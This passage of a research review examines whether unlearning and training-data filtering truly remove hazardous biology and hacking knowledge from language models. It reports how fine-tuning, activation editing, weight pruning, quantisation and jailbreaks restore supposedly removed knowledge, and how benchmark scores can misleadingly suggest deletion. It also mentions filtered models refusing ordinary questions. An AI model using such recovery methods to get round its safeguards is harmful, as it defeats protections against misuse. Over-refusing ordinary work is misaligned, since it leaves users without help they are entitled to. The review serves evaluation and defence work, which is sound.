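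The forget set contained biology papers and documents about hacking, and the retain set came from Wikipedia. The table shows accuracy before and after RMU. The last column is MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Guessing would give 25 percent accuracy on all three tests.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
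| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

RMU caused only small overall losses on MMLU, but Li and colleagues found that it greatly reduced accuracy on introductory virology and computer security. These subjects are related to the knowledge RMU targeted, but they also cover material that biologists and system administrators might need.

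They also probed the model's activations for hidden knowledge, and the probes did only slightly better than guessing. An automated attack that had extracted answers from the original Yi model in fewer than 50 steps produced only gibberish from the unlearned model after 2,500 steps. However, they tried this on only one question from each subject, and they wrote that because RMU changes just three layers, it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". They left retraining attacks out of scope because a company that runs a model on its own servers can apply unlearning as the last step before release. That is reasonable unless someone steals the weights and retrains the model.

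### A near-chance score with nothing deleted

*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, May 2026) reports a method that cut Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions from 43.10 to 26.47 percent without changing the model's weights. MMLU accuracy fell only slightly, from 58.90 to 58.05 percent. Both results are slightly better than RMU's on the same model.

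The method works while the model is answering. Beforehand, the developer sorts the forget set into topics and records the average activations for each one. When a user sends a prompt, a small separate model compares it with those topics. If the prompt is close enough to one, the system rotates the main model's activations away from that topic's direction. Otherwise, the main model answers as usual. This is more like a classifier that weakens answers than like deletion.

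Turani and colleagues write that the forgotten content "stays in the parameters" and that anyone who has the weights, or who removes the stored directions, can recover the original model. They propose the method for models that stay on a company's servers. But a company that published only the two pairs of scores could truthfully report that scores on hazardous knowledge had fallen almost to chance, even though the model still contained all of that knowledge.

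Comparing the model's answers with those of a model that never saw the material also can't show whether the knowledge is gone. The TOFU benchmark teaches a model facts about invented authors, then makes it unlearn some of them. A statistical test compares the result with a model that never learned about those authors, and treats the two as indistinguishable if the p-value is above 0.05. When the task was to forget 1 percent of the authors, the method passed easily, with p-values of 0.77 on a 1-billion-parameter model and 0.92 on a 3-billion-parameter one, although every fact was still in the weights. The test is also weak when there are few questions. With five times as many authors to forget, the smaller model failed, with a p-value of 0.0014.

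The method depends on detecting the topic, which it sometimes fails to do. In the TOFU experiments, it detected 86 percent of questions about forgotten authors, and 74 percent when the researchers wrapped the same questions in known jailbreaks. The unmodified model answered the rest.

### Bringing the knowledge back

Researchers had started to recover supposedly unlearned knowledge well before this. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* reports that in 2024 Jakub Łucki and colleagues edited the activations of an unlearned model and raised its WMDP biology score to 64.7 percent, slightly above the 64.4 percent it had scored before unlearning. They also found that removing between 0.9 and 2.4 percent of a model's weights raised scores by at least 10 percentage points, regardless of the unlearning method used. Deeb and Roger's retraining tests, from the same year, also suggested that unlearned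 knowledge could be recovered.

Later studies found even easier ways to recover the knowledge. Ataee and Triantafillou list experiments in which it returned after fine-tuning on harmless text, and in one case after a single step of fine-tuning. It can also return through quantisation, rounding the weights so that the model takes up less memory. People who run open-weight models on their own computers routinely do this, so they could undo unlearning by accident.

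In September 2026, Ataee and Triantafillou put many unlearning methods through the same retraining test. They applied each method to Llama-3.1-8B, then fine-tuned the resulting model on 50 documents from the forget set for five passes, with a limit of 500 steps. Accuracy on the hazard questions rose by 27 percentage points for the model treated with RMU and by 30 for the one treated with a variant called Adaptive-RMU.

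Those gains nearly equal the accuracy that the methods had removed. RMU had cut accuracy by 48 percent of its original value. The study's other figures imply that this value was around 0.6, so the loss was a little under 0.3.

Some of the gain could be new learning, because the study had no comparison model that had never seen the material, but this probably explains little of it. The same 50 documents raised scores by less than 0.01 in models that unlearning had barely changed, so the documents apparently contained little that the original model didn't already know. The attack was also mild, and a stronger one would recover more.

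The study also measured how much each method had changed the model internally. For every weight, the researchers calculated how strongly a small change to it would affect the loss on the forget set, and compared the results before and after unlearning. Across 11 models, larger internal changes went with more recovery (rank correlation 0.65). Much of this correlation may come from three methods that hardly changed the model. Those models had forgotten nothing, so they had nothing to recover. The correlation is a good reason not to accept a large internal change as proof of deletion, but it is too weak to predict how any particular model will respond to retraining.

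### Forgotten or broken

Some models in the study regained almost none of the targeted knowledge, but they also did worse on other subjects. The table shows four of the methods. The neighbouring questions cover safe topics such as college biology and computer security. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, in this case Wikipedia articles, and a factor of 1 means no change.

| Method | Accuracy lost on hazard questions | Accuracy lost on neighbouring questions | Perplexity on ordinary text | Accuracy regained by retraining |
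|---|---|---|---|---|
| Align-then-unlearn | 0.1% | 1.6% | × 1 | less than 0.01 |
| RMU | 48% | 28% | × 1 | 0.27 |
| Adaptive-RMU | 54% | 49% | × 1 | 0.30 |
| Gradient ascent | 55% | 57% | about × 1,000 | at most 0.01 |

Accuracy losses are given as shares of the original accuracy. Gradient ascent, which raises the training loss on the forget set, left the model unable to predict an encyclopedia article, so the model's failure to relearn doesn't show whether the dangerous knowledge was gone. A test that covered only hazard questions and retraining would still rank this method best. Align-then-unlearn also regained nothing, but for the opposite reason.

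If unlearning removed the hazardous knowledge, the model would become less accurate on the hazard questions, stay as accurate on neighbouring subjects, predict ordinary text as well as before, and relearn the knowledge slowly. No method in the study met all four conditions. RMU came closest on the first three, but the model still lost more than a quarter of its accuracy on neighbouring subjects.

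The results depend on the model as well as the method. RMU hardly changed the largest model in the study, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, so a developer can't assume that a method tested on one model will work on another.

Diamant and colleagues examined the damage to neighbouring subjects more closely in August 2026. They wrote 100 safe questions each on biology and cybersecurity, as close as possible to the topics of the hazard questions. They also attacked the unlearned models in several ways and recorded the highest hazard score that any attack achieved. These are the biology results for Llama-3-8B:

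| Method | Hazard questions, asked directly | Hazard questions, best attack | Safe neighbouring questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 69% | – | 100% | 60% |
| RMU | 25% | 28% | 26% | 40% |
| ELM | 33% | 49% | 48% | 54% |
| NPO | 29% | 54% | 36% | 49% |
| SimNPO | 26% | 60% | 29% | 37% |
| OrthoGrad | 27% | 62% | 38% | 54% |

The five methods score similarly on direct questions. Under attack, OrthoGrad's score rises most of the way back to the original, while RMU's hardly changes. But RMU also lowered this model's MMLU score by a third and reduced its accuracy on the safe biology questions to chance, so part of its resistance probably comes from general damage to the model.

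RMU did better on Zephyr-7B, which the researchers tested using weights published by RMU's inventors. MMLU accuracy fell by only one point, and the best attack raised the hazard score from 32 to 36 percent. But accuracy on the safe biology questions dropped from 98 to 47 percent. RMU can therefore withstand prompt attacks without ruining the whole model, but the model loses much of its ability to answer legitimate biology questions.

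The exact size of these losses is uncertain. An AI model wrote the safe questions, and a human expert checked only the cybersecurity ones. The original Llama model answered every safe biology question correctly but only 69 percent of those on WMDP, so the safe questions must be considerably easier. Still, a fall from 100 percent to near chance is serious damage.

Most of the successful attacks needed access to the weights. Against OrthoGrad, the best attack with that access reached 62 percent, while two attacks that used only prompts stayed at about 25 percent. ELM was an exception, since a long conversation alone raised its biology score on Zephyr-7B from 27 to 54 percent. In general, though, these results support Li and colleagues' recommendation to use unlearning for models that stay on a company's servers, where it leaves less for jailbreaks to extract. They suggest offering the unlearned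 model to the public and the original to vetted researchers. Anthropic later did something similar with Fable and Mythos, using classifiers.

### Methods that hold up better

Several papers from 2026 try to explain why knowledge returns so easily. *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes it to suppressors, parts of the model that training recruits to block the knowledge without erasing it. Its method limits which parts training can activate, to make it harder for new suppressors to form. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) finds that most methods change the main directions in which activations vary and leave the minor ones alone. Retraining quickly reverses changes to the main directions, but changes to the minor ones are harder to reverse. The paper's method therefore targets the minor directions, and models treated with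 it relearned less on the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP than models treated with existing methods.

Both explanations could be right. People haven't spent years trying to break either method, and RMU also looked strong in the paper that introduced it.

Other new methods improve on older ones but still fall short. In tests of *BLADE* (2026), an AI judge found almost no trace of the forgotten facts in the model's answers, but the results worsened after the model trained on the forget set just once. That test is somewhat unfair because it reteaches the model the facts. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) runs the same test on its own method but includes a model retrained without the facts for comparison. Its method resisted relearning better than three older ones but worse than the retrained model, so some of the knowledge had probably survived.

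The most promising approach moves the model's behaviour into new weights. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* applies an ordinary unlearning method, then trains a fresh model with random weights to reproduce the unlearned model's outputs. The unlearned model may still contain the dangerous knowledge, but little of it appears in its outputs, so the new model has little chance to learn it.

The first test used a small model trained on equal amounts of English and Korean text. After ordinary unlearning, the model quickly relearned Korean. Fresh models trained on the unlearned model's outputs took much longer to learn it, in some cases nearly as long as a model that had seen only English. The approach also worked for arithmetic, where the model had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. It worked less well when the initial unlearning was poor. For example,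 RMU left the arithmetic model with only 62 percent accuracy on the skills it was supposed to keep, compared with 80 percent for another method, and the fresh model trained on its outputs was less resistant to relearning.

Training a fresh model is expensive, so the researchers also tested a cheaper version called UNDO. It damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs them by training on the undamaged model's outputs:

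θ_damaged = (1 − α) × θ_unlearned + α × β × N

N is random noise, β sets its size and α sets how much of the original weights to replace. With α at 0 the weights stay as they were, and with both α and β at 1 the model starts again from random weights. More damage makes relearning harder but repair slower. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80 percent of the computing power. It also needed labels for only 0.01 percent of the training data, whereas filtering requires checking all of it.

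These savings come from models with about 100 million parameters. In a more realistic test on WMDP, with a 2-billion-parameter model from Google, UNDO again slowed relearning, but it lowered MMLU accuracy by 4.88 percent on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off between slower relearning and lost accuracy. The researchers suspect they did too little repair training, since they used only 0.015 percent as much data as the model's original training. A company could afford more repair training, but nobody has yet shown that it would be enough for a leading model, and 60 percent of the cost of training one is still a lot of money.

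The extra cost is much smaller when a company already plans to distil a large model into a cheaper one, as many do. The company could first apply unlearning to the large model to suppress the dangerous material, then train the small one on its outputs. The small model would then be harder to misuse even if its weights were public. The large model would still contain the knowledge and need other protection.

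### The state of the field in 2026

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* sorts unlearning results into three levels. In behavioural suppression, the model stops giving the unwanted answers to ordinary prompts. In representation-level attenuation, the knowledge inside the model is weaker but still partly recoverable. In true forgetting, the model is equivalent to one trained without the data to be forgotten. The survey finds that none of the method families it reviews achieves true forgetting, which it considers the minimum useful defence for hazardous knowledge.

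That minimum is stricter than some developers need. The August stress tests suggest that suppression has some value if attackers can only send prompts. The survey also concentrates on methods that adjust an existing model's weights, so its conclusion applies less to training a fresh model on the outputs of an unlearned one. But for open-weight models the strict standard seems about right, because an attacker can use every recovery method described above.

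Researchers, AI companies and government institutes from 13 countries reached a similar view after a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. They agreed that unlearning can make models safer but sacrifices some beneficial uses. They called its lack of robustness a persistent challenge and made better methods for open-weight models a research priority. They cited a 2025 review by Stephen Casper and colleagues, which found that even the best tamper-resistant methods withstood only several hundred steps of fine-tuning when other researchers attacked them. Ataee and Triantafillou used about 500 steps for the unlearning itself, so an attacker may need no more work to undo it than the developer needed to do it.

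## Leaving dangerous material out of training

Unlearning starts with a model that already has the dangerous knowledge. Developers can also leave the material out of the training data, so that the model never learns from it. Testing this properly is expensive because researchers have to train the same model from scratch at least twice, once with the material and once without. O'Brien and colleagues did this in August 2025 for *Deep Ignorance*, the source of several tests described earlier.

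### How the Deep Ignorance filter works

The researchers wanted a model that knew as little as possible about the biology in the WMDP hazard test but was otherwise ordinary. Training sets contain hundreds of millions of documents, far too many for experts to read, so the filter gives everything a crude check and only the suspicious documents a careful one:

1. A language model read 24,453 documents on the unwanted subjects and extracted a list of telltale terms, such as "pathogen".
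2. A program searched every training document for these terms. More than 90 percent of the documents passed this check and went straight into the training set.
3. A small classifier, which the researchers had trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, read the flagged ones and scored how likely each was to be about the unwanted subjects.
4. The researchers dropped every document that scored above a threshold.

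The researchers trained one model on unfiltered data and others with a strong or a weak version of this filter. The strong version skipped the classifier and dropped every document the word list flagged, which was 8.42 percent of documents in the main phase of training and 9.36 percent in a shorter final phase with more specialised text. The weak version used the classifier only in the final phase, where it dropped 4.96 percent of documents. The classifier therefore cleared nearly half of what the word list flagged in that phase, which gives some idea of how much harmless science a word list removes.

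Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. To reach that total, the filtered models trained on some of their remaining text twice. Filtering took a day and a half on 80 AI chips, and the classifier used less than 1 percent as much computing power as training. But a developer who later wants a different filter has to train the model again, which takes far more computing power than the filtering.

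### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues tested biology knowledge with their two stricter versions of WMDP, which make it harder to guess the answer from the choices. The filtered models did no better than chance on the version that hides the list of choices. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model, but circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's processing of dangerous topics, lowered scores further.

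The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on common sense, reading comprehension and general knowledge outside biology. O'Brien and colleagues caution that removing this much text could still change a model in ways that standard tests miss.

They also trained models on false information about biological threats. They had another AI model rewrite the papers to include errors, then mixed the results into the final phase of training. This often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazard test. The researchers suspect that even wrong biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

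### Ten thousand steps of retraining

To test whether fine-tuning could restore the missing knowledge, the researchers trained the models on the same 24,453 documents that had supplied the word list. This attack ran for up to 10,000 steps and covered about 305 million tokens. Attackers had usually undone earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted the attack more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training.

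A second experiment trained the models only on harmless Wikipedia text. This quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' hazard scores unchanged. The result may be the study's best evidence that filtering keeps models from acquiring dangerous knowledge rather than hiding it, since Wikipedia articles on unrelated subjects can't teach a model much virology.

Resistance to the first attack is less impressive given how little the attack costs. The 305 million tokens are about 1/1,800 of the model's original training data. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such run takes about ten hours on a single high-end chip and costs around $50. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run thousands.

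They think the harder part would be getting good data, which they suggest could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help. They base this on what WMDP cost to make, but much of that money paid for exam questions, which an attacker doesn't need. On the other hand, their own attack used the same documents the filter was built around, and a real attacker would be unlikely to have such a good match. Nobody has measured how much worse an attack with poorer data would do. For an open-weight model, the protection seems to depend mostly on how hard the missing texts are to collect.

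Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information supplied in the prompt, as the earlier test with research abstracts showed. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this and made the model more resistant to prompts containing worked examples, but not to fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

### Filtering as models grow

The *Deep Ignorance* results would be of little use to companies that build larger models if filtering became less effective as models grew. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested whether it does in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using language models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Models that small have hardly any dangerous abilities to measure, so the researchers used medicine as a stand-in and tried to remove it while keeping biology, the most closely related subject.

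Rathi and Radford also tried filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents. If an article about indoor farming mentions E. coli once, a document filter has to keep the mention or discard the article. Short passages matter, since GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from phrases scattered through English documents. Rathi and Radford trained a classifier to mark individual tokens as medical. In one version, the model can still read the marked tokens but is not trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaces them.

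They express the effect as a loss of efficiency:

slowdown = computing power used to train the filtered model ÷ computing power an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

For the largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, document filtering slowed learning by a factor of about 30 and token removal by more than 7,000. Both figures grew with model size. The researchers scaled up training data along with the models, so computing power grew roughly with the square of the number of parameters. A slowdown of 7,000 therefore means the largest model was about as good at medical text as an ordinary model with 21 million parameters. No model they trained was that small, so the exact figure appears to rest on extrapolation, but the effect is clearly large.

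The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions and slightly lower than unfiltered models on biology, with no noticeable loss on other sciences or non-science subjects. They still answered everyday health questions, and one wrote that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer or heart disease. A model that lacks knowledge may still answer confidently, so developers would also want it to refuse such questions.

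After refusal training, the model trained with medical tokens removed declined medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary ones. The model trained with whole medical documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think that refusal training mainly teaches the filtered models to tell familiar material from unfamiliar material. These models were also worse at distinguishing one medical field from another, so a developer couldn't easily get them to discuss neurology but refuse questions about infectious disease.

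### How much retraining a larger model needs

The slowdown measures how far behind a filtered model starts, not how long an attacker needs to catch up. Among Rathi and Radford's largest models, one trained with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens to catch up as one unlearned with RMU. A model trained with document filtering, the kind of filtering *Deep Ignorance* used, needed only 1.5 times as many as the RMU model.

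*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) found even less resistance to fine-tuning. A model with about 1 billion parameters, trained on data with medical documents filtered out, caught up after fine-tuning on 100,000 tokens, about the length of a short novel. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* needed hundreds of millions. The papers measure catching up differently, which probably explains much of the gap. *DETER* measures when the model predicts medical papers as well as an unfiltered model does, which partly depends on learning how those papers are written. *Deep Ignorance* tested whether models could answer questions. A model may learn the style of a subject long before it can provide useful information about it.

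Glarou and Jaggi's main contribution is a method to supplement filtering. Every 50 steps during training, they take one step that makes the model worse at predicting some of the medical documents they had filtered out. This technique, called gradient ascent, wrecked models when researchers used it for unlearning, but it did little general damage when spread through the whole of training.

| Safeguard, in a model of about 1 billion parameters | Fine-tuning tokens needed to catch up |
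|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with suppression during training | 2.09 million |

The advantage over document filtering alone grew from a factor of 3 in the smallest model to 20 in the largest, but the number being multiplied is very small. At ordinary efficiency, fine-tuning a model this size on 2 million tokens takes less than a minute on one modern AI chip. Later in the attack, the suppressed model also lost its lead over the token-filtered one on medical questions. The method is worth testing at a larger scale, and nobody should rely on it before then.

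### Virus proteins

Filtering is also the usual safeguard for AI models that work on biological sequences. The training data for Evo 2, a DNA model, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect plants, animals and other complex organisms. The data for ESM3-open, a protein model, excluded many viral proteins. Such models are small and usually open-weight, so anyone with the removed sequences can try to restore the missing knowledge by training the model on them.

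In October 2026 Maiwald and colleagues measured how hard that is. They trained protein models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters. These models learn by filling in hidden parts of amino acid chains, much as a language model learns from text. One version of each model was trained without viral proteins or their close relatives.

Filtering viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at viral proteins, especially the larger models, but barely changed their performance on other proteins. In one test, the models predicted how mutations affect a protein. From the smallest model to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36 percent as much as unfiltered ones on mutations in viral proteins, but 99 percent as much on other mutations.

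The loss varied a good deal between virus families. Most of it was on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, which the unfiltered models had learned best. Filtering made almost no difference on mutations in the influenza family. A filter can't remove an ability the model would hardly have had without it, so a developer's statement that it removed all viral data is little evidence of how much filtering reduced the model's ability with any particular virus.

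Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance. Even for the largest model, this cost less than $80, and most of the sequences are in public databases. The cost rose with model size. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models also needed more fine-tuning data as a share of their original training data, whereas Rathi and Radford had found that the share shrank. Part of the disagreement may come from how much data they used to train their models. Rathi and Radford used more data for larger models, which makes a fixed amount of fine-tuning a smaller share, while Maiwald and colleagues used the same amount for every model.

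Each version was trained only once, for less time than the original model it copied, so small differences between sizes may be due to chance. The study also measures skill with viral proteins, which is different from the ability to cause harm.

### The distance to the largest models

All these models are very small by current standards. Kimi K3, at 2.8 trillion parameters, is about 400 times as large as the *Deep Ignorance* models and 1,500 times as large as Rathi and Radford's largest. The unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model answered about half of the public WMDP biology questions correctly, while Meta's 405-billion-parameter model scored 85 percent in FAR.AI's safety gap tests.

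The trends so far are mostly encouraging for developers. If the cost of recovery in the protein models kept rising in proportion to their size, the same attack on a model as large as Kimi K3 would cost roughly $44,000 to $74,000. That would deter a hobbyist but not a government or a well-funded group. This estimate is a long extrapolation from one kind of model to another, and the cost would be lower if only part of the large model ran for each token.

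A large model may also work out part of what the filter removed by reasoning from what it did learn. These experiments can't show this problem, because a small model is mostly limited to what was in its training texts. The best evidence comes from companies' own products, although it concerns hacking rather than biology.

### What Anthropic held back from the Opus models

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on April 16, 2026, nine days after announcing that it would restrict access to a more capable model, Mythos Preview, because of its hacking skills. In the release post, Anthropic said it had tried during training to "differentially reduce" Opus 4.7's cyber capabilities, meaning to lower them without affecting its other capabilities. Bathgate's *‘We experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities’* takes its title from Anthropic's account. The post does not describe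 the method or give the scores the model would have had without it.

The published scores suggest that the new training had a small effect at most. On CyberGym, which asks a model to reproduce known software flaws from a description, Opus 4.7 scored 73.1 percent and its predecessor 73.8 percent. Most of its other scores rose, so the new training may have caused the drop. But its web search score also fell, by more than four points, and Anthropic was presumably not trying to lower that score.

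Classifiers lowered scores far more in the same test. With Anthropic's standard blocks switched on, Opus 4.7's score fell from 73.1 to 7.1 percent, and the next model, Opus 4.8, fell from 78.8 to 1.0 percent, according to Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8. Nobody was trying to get around the blocks, so these results show the classifiers at their best. The comparison still shows why a company might prefer classifiers to changes in training, even though they leave the ability in the model.

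Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) says that the company intentionally avoided training Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on cyber tasks. This is simpler than filtering the training text, but weaker. Models also learn by practising tasks after they have read that text, and Anthropic left out deliberate practice at hacking. A model trained this way can still read about security and practise ordinary programming.

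Both models improved at hacking anyway. The table gives results from Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, with safeguards off. Mythos 5 is the model behind Fable 5.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a new flaw in open-source software, share of targets | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Turning such a flaw into a complete exploit, out of about 830 targets | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| At least partial success with known Firefox crashes | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
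| Full working exploit from a known Firefox crash | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| Complete exploits of flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, in 410 attempts | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Multi-stage attack scenarios completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Anthropic says Opus 5 comes close to Mythos 5 at finding flaws but remains substantially behind at exploiting them. That summary is accurate but gives little sense of how much exploitation improved. Although Opus 5 wasn't trained on cyber tasks, its success rate on Firefox exploits was about six times that of the previous generation, and it produced 99 complete exploits of Chrome's JavaScript engine, up from 2.

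The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 5 on simulated company networks and found it about as capable as Mythos 5. It completed one full attack in 8 of 10 tries. On a second network with basic defences, it got further than any other model the institute had tested, though on average it completed fewer steps than Mythos 5. No human defenders opposed it, and it started with access to the network. The system card includes the institute's findings in full. The launch post states only that Opus 5 remains behind Mythos 5 in offensive cybersecurity, and omits the institute's finding that the two were about equally capable.

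### Why hacking skill comes with general skill

To exploit a software flaw, a model has to understand unfamiliar code, work out why the program fails, form a plan, try it and fix what went wrong. A programmer does nearly all of this when repairing a bug. Training that makes a model a better and more persistent programmer therefore also makes it a better attacker, even if nobody rewards it for an attack.

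A third model, Claude Sonnet 5, fits this explanation. Anthropic says that it did not optimise this less capable model for cyber tasks either. Sonnet 5 completed 3.3 percent of the multi-stage scenarios, compared with 24.4 percent for Opus 4.8 and 33.7 percent for Opus 5. These scores follow the models' general ability. If the lack of special training were what limited the models, their scores should have been closer together.

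The pattern appears at more than one company. In the institute's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete a simulated attack on a company network. The Decoder reports that the institute sees such skills as increasingly a by-product of progress in programming and working independently, and that they don't need to be trained explicitly.

It is much harder to say what avoiding cyber training achieved. The obvious comparison is between Opus 5 and Mythos 5, whose success rates on full Firefox exploits differ by 36 percentage points. That difference is the sum of two others:

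observed gap = (Mythos 5 − Mythos 5 without cyber training) + (Mythos 5 without cyber training − Opus 5)

The first bracket is the effect of the training. The second is the effect of every other difference between the models, which may include size, data and training time. Only the total is known, because the intermediate model doesn't exist. If Mythos 5 had no special cyber training either, the first bracket would be zero and the whole gap would come from the other differences.

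Some evidence suggests that the training mattered somewhat. Opus 5 matches or beats the stronger model on several general programming tests and nearly matches it at finding flaws, so a general weakness doesn't easily explain why it lags at exploiting them. But exploiting flaws is harder than finding them, so a slightly weaker model might fall behind there first. In a later comparison, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all the company's cyber tests, but Mythos 5.1 is a newer and different model, so the gap may not come from the training.

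Anthropic could settle the question by training one model both ways, as O'Brien and colleagues did. This would be very expensive with a leading model, but a smaller version might be enough to show whether the gap is real. In the meantime, the statement "we did not train it on cyber tasks" describes how a company made a model but is weak evidence of what the model can do. Anthropic evidently agrees, since it measured Opus 5's skills and put classifiers on it.

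O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering should work best on knowledge like the precise scientific facts it removed in their study, which a model can learn only from a small share of its training documents. Filtering out toxic language has worked less well in other studies, perhaps because a general disposition such as rudeness doesn't depend on particular facts. Hacking is neither a set of precise facts nor a general disposition, at least not neatly, but a developer who wanted to remove it would have to filter out much of the material that makes a model good at programming.

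Filtering may not keep working well for biology, because it guarantees less as models become able to work out more for themselves. Anthropic's Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models on the test with the harmless virus's shell, though they had not been trained for that task.

### What other developers say they filter

AI companies commonly filter their training data for safety, but they reveal little about how they do it. Rathi and Radford write that most leading developers do some basic filtering, citing documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta. OpenAI has said that it removed some material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data of its open-weight gpt-oss models. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed such statements in 2025 and found that none explained precisely what the company had removed, how much it had removed, what method it had used,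 or how it had checked the result.

The Opus 5 system card is similarly brief, saying that Anthropic used "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification". This description is too general to show whether the filtering removed weapons research or just spam.

An outsider therefore can't tell a serious filter from a token one. The word list in *Deep Ignorance* removed 8 or 9 percent of documents and measurably reduced the model's hazardous knowledge. A list with a few dozen rare terms might remove almost nothing, yet a company could describe either filter in the same words. This leaves room for safety washing, because the claim sounds impressive even when the filter does little. It would help if companies published hazard scores for a small model trained with and without the filter, which wouldn't require releasing the dangerous documents or the list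 of terms.

### Who loses when the knowledge is missing

A company can exempt people it trusts from refusals and classifiers, but a model trained on filtered data has nothing extra to offer them. The same virology paper may help both a vaccine researcher and someone trying to make a virus more dangerous, and the company has to keep or drop it before knowing who will use the model. O'Brien and colleagues didn't have to decide which material was too dangerous to include, because they used an existing test as their target. A company has to decide for itself, and wherever it draws the line, it will leave out material that some scientists need.

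Security work shows how valuable the exceptions can be. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that business customers could use Mythos 5 to scan their own code for flaws. Anthropic also offered $35 million in credits to organisations that protect open-source software. A model that had never learned to find flaws could not do this work. Such uses also give a company a commercial reason to keep these abilities in its models and control access to them, and outsiders should bear that in mind when it says that removal is impractical.

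A company can reduce the loss if the model stays on its servers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest letting trusted users connect a filtered model to a restricted library of dangerous papers, since the model can still use information in its prompt. That ability is a problem for open-weight developers, but it is useful here. Maiwald and colleagues describe another approach, which confines the dangerous knowledge to a small set of weights during training. The developer can then delete those weights from the public version and keep them for vetted users, so one training run produces both models. Other researchers have tested this idea in models of up to 5 billion parameters.

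Open-weight developers can't use a restricted library in this way, because they don't control what people connect to their models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, points out that a model trained without a dangerous capability may still acquire it through outside tools such as online search. How much this matters depends on what is online. A search tool can find published papers but not practical experience that no one has written down, and a model trained on those papers would lack that experience too.

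Retraining is a more serious problem for open-weight models, though filtering may still help. Many people who would ask a chatbot a dangerous question don't know how to fine-tune a model and don't have suitable papers to train it on, although they could download someone else's retrained copy. Filtering is more effective when a company keeps its weights private. Users can't retrain the model freely, a jailbreak can't extract facts the model never learned, and anyone who stole the weights would still have to find the missing material and teach it to the model.

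## What companies publish as evidence of safety

Most people can't retrain a model or spend days attacking it to find out whether a dangerous ability is gone or only blocked. They have to judge from what the company publishes, mainly scores on standard tests (benchmarks) and the system card that comes with a new model.

### Safety scores that measure capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) introduced the narrower use of "safety washing" in *Safetywashing*, to mean presenting general gains in capability as progress in safety. They suspected that many safety benchmarks made this easy, because a more capable model would score better on them.

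To check, they gave 26 chat models 12 tests of general ability, in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then reduced each model's 12 scores to one, using principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of the tests on which the models differ most. Let B be the table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and every column rescaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If PC₁ is the list of weights, then

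capability score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

This one number accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in all 12 tests. Ren and colleagues compared it with each safety benchmark, scored so that higher always means safer:

capability correlation = Spearman correlation between capability scores and safety scores

A Spearman correlation measures how similarly two lists rank the models. It is 1 if the orders are the same, −1 if they are opposite, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

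In an invented example with two positively correlated ability tests, each test gets a weight of about 0.71. A model that is 1.2 standard deviations above average on one and 0.8 above on the other therefore has a capability score of 0.71 × (1.2 + 0.8) = 1.42. If this method ranks five models A, B, C, D, E from most to least capable, a truthfulness test that ranks them A, B, C, E, D has a capability correlation of 0.9, and a jailbreak test that ranks them C, E, A, D, B has one of −0.3. A company that replaced model E with model A could announce a big improvement in truthfulness without doing any safety work.

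These are some of the results for real benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What it is meant to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attacks | −0.31 |
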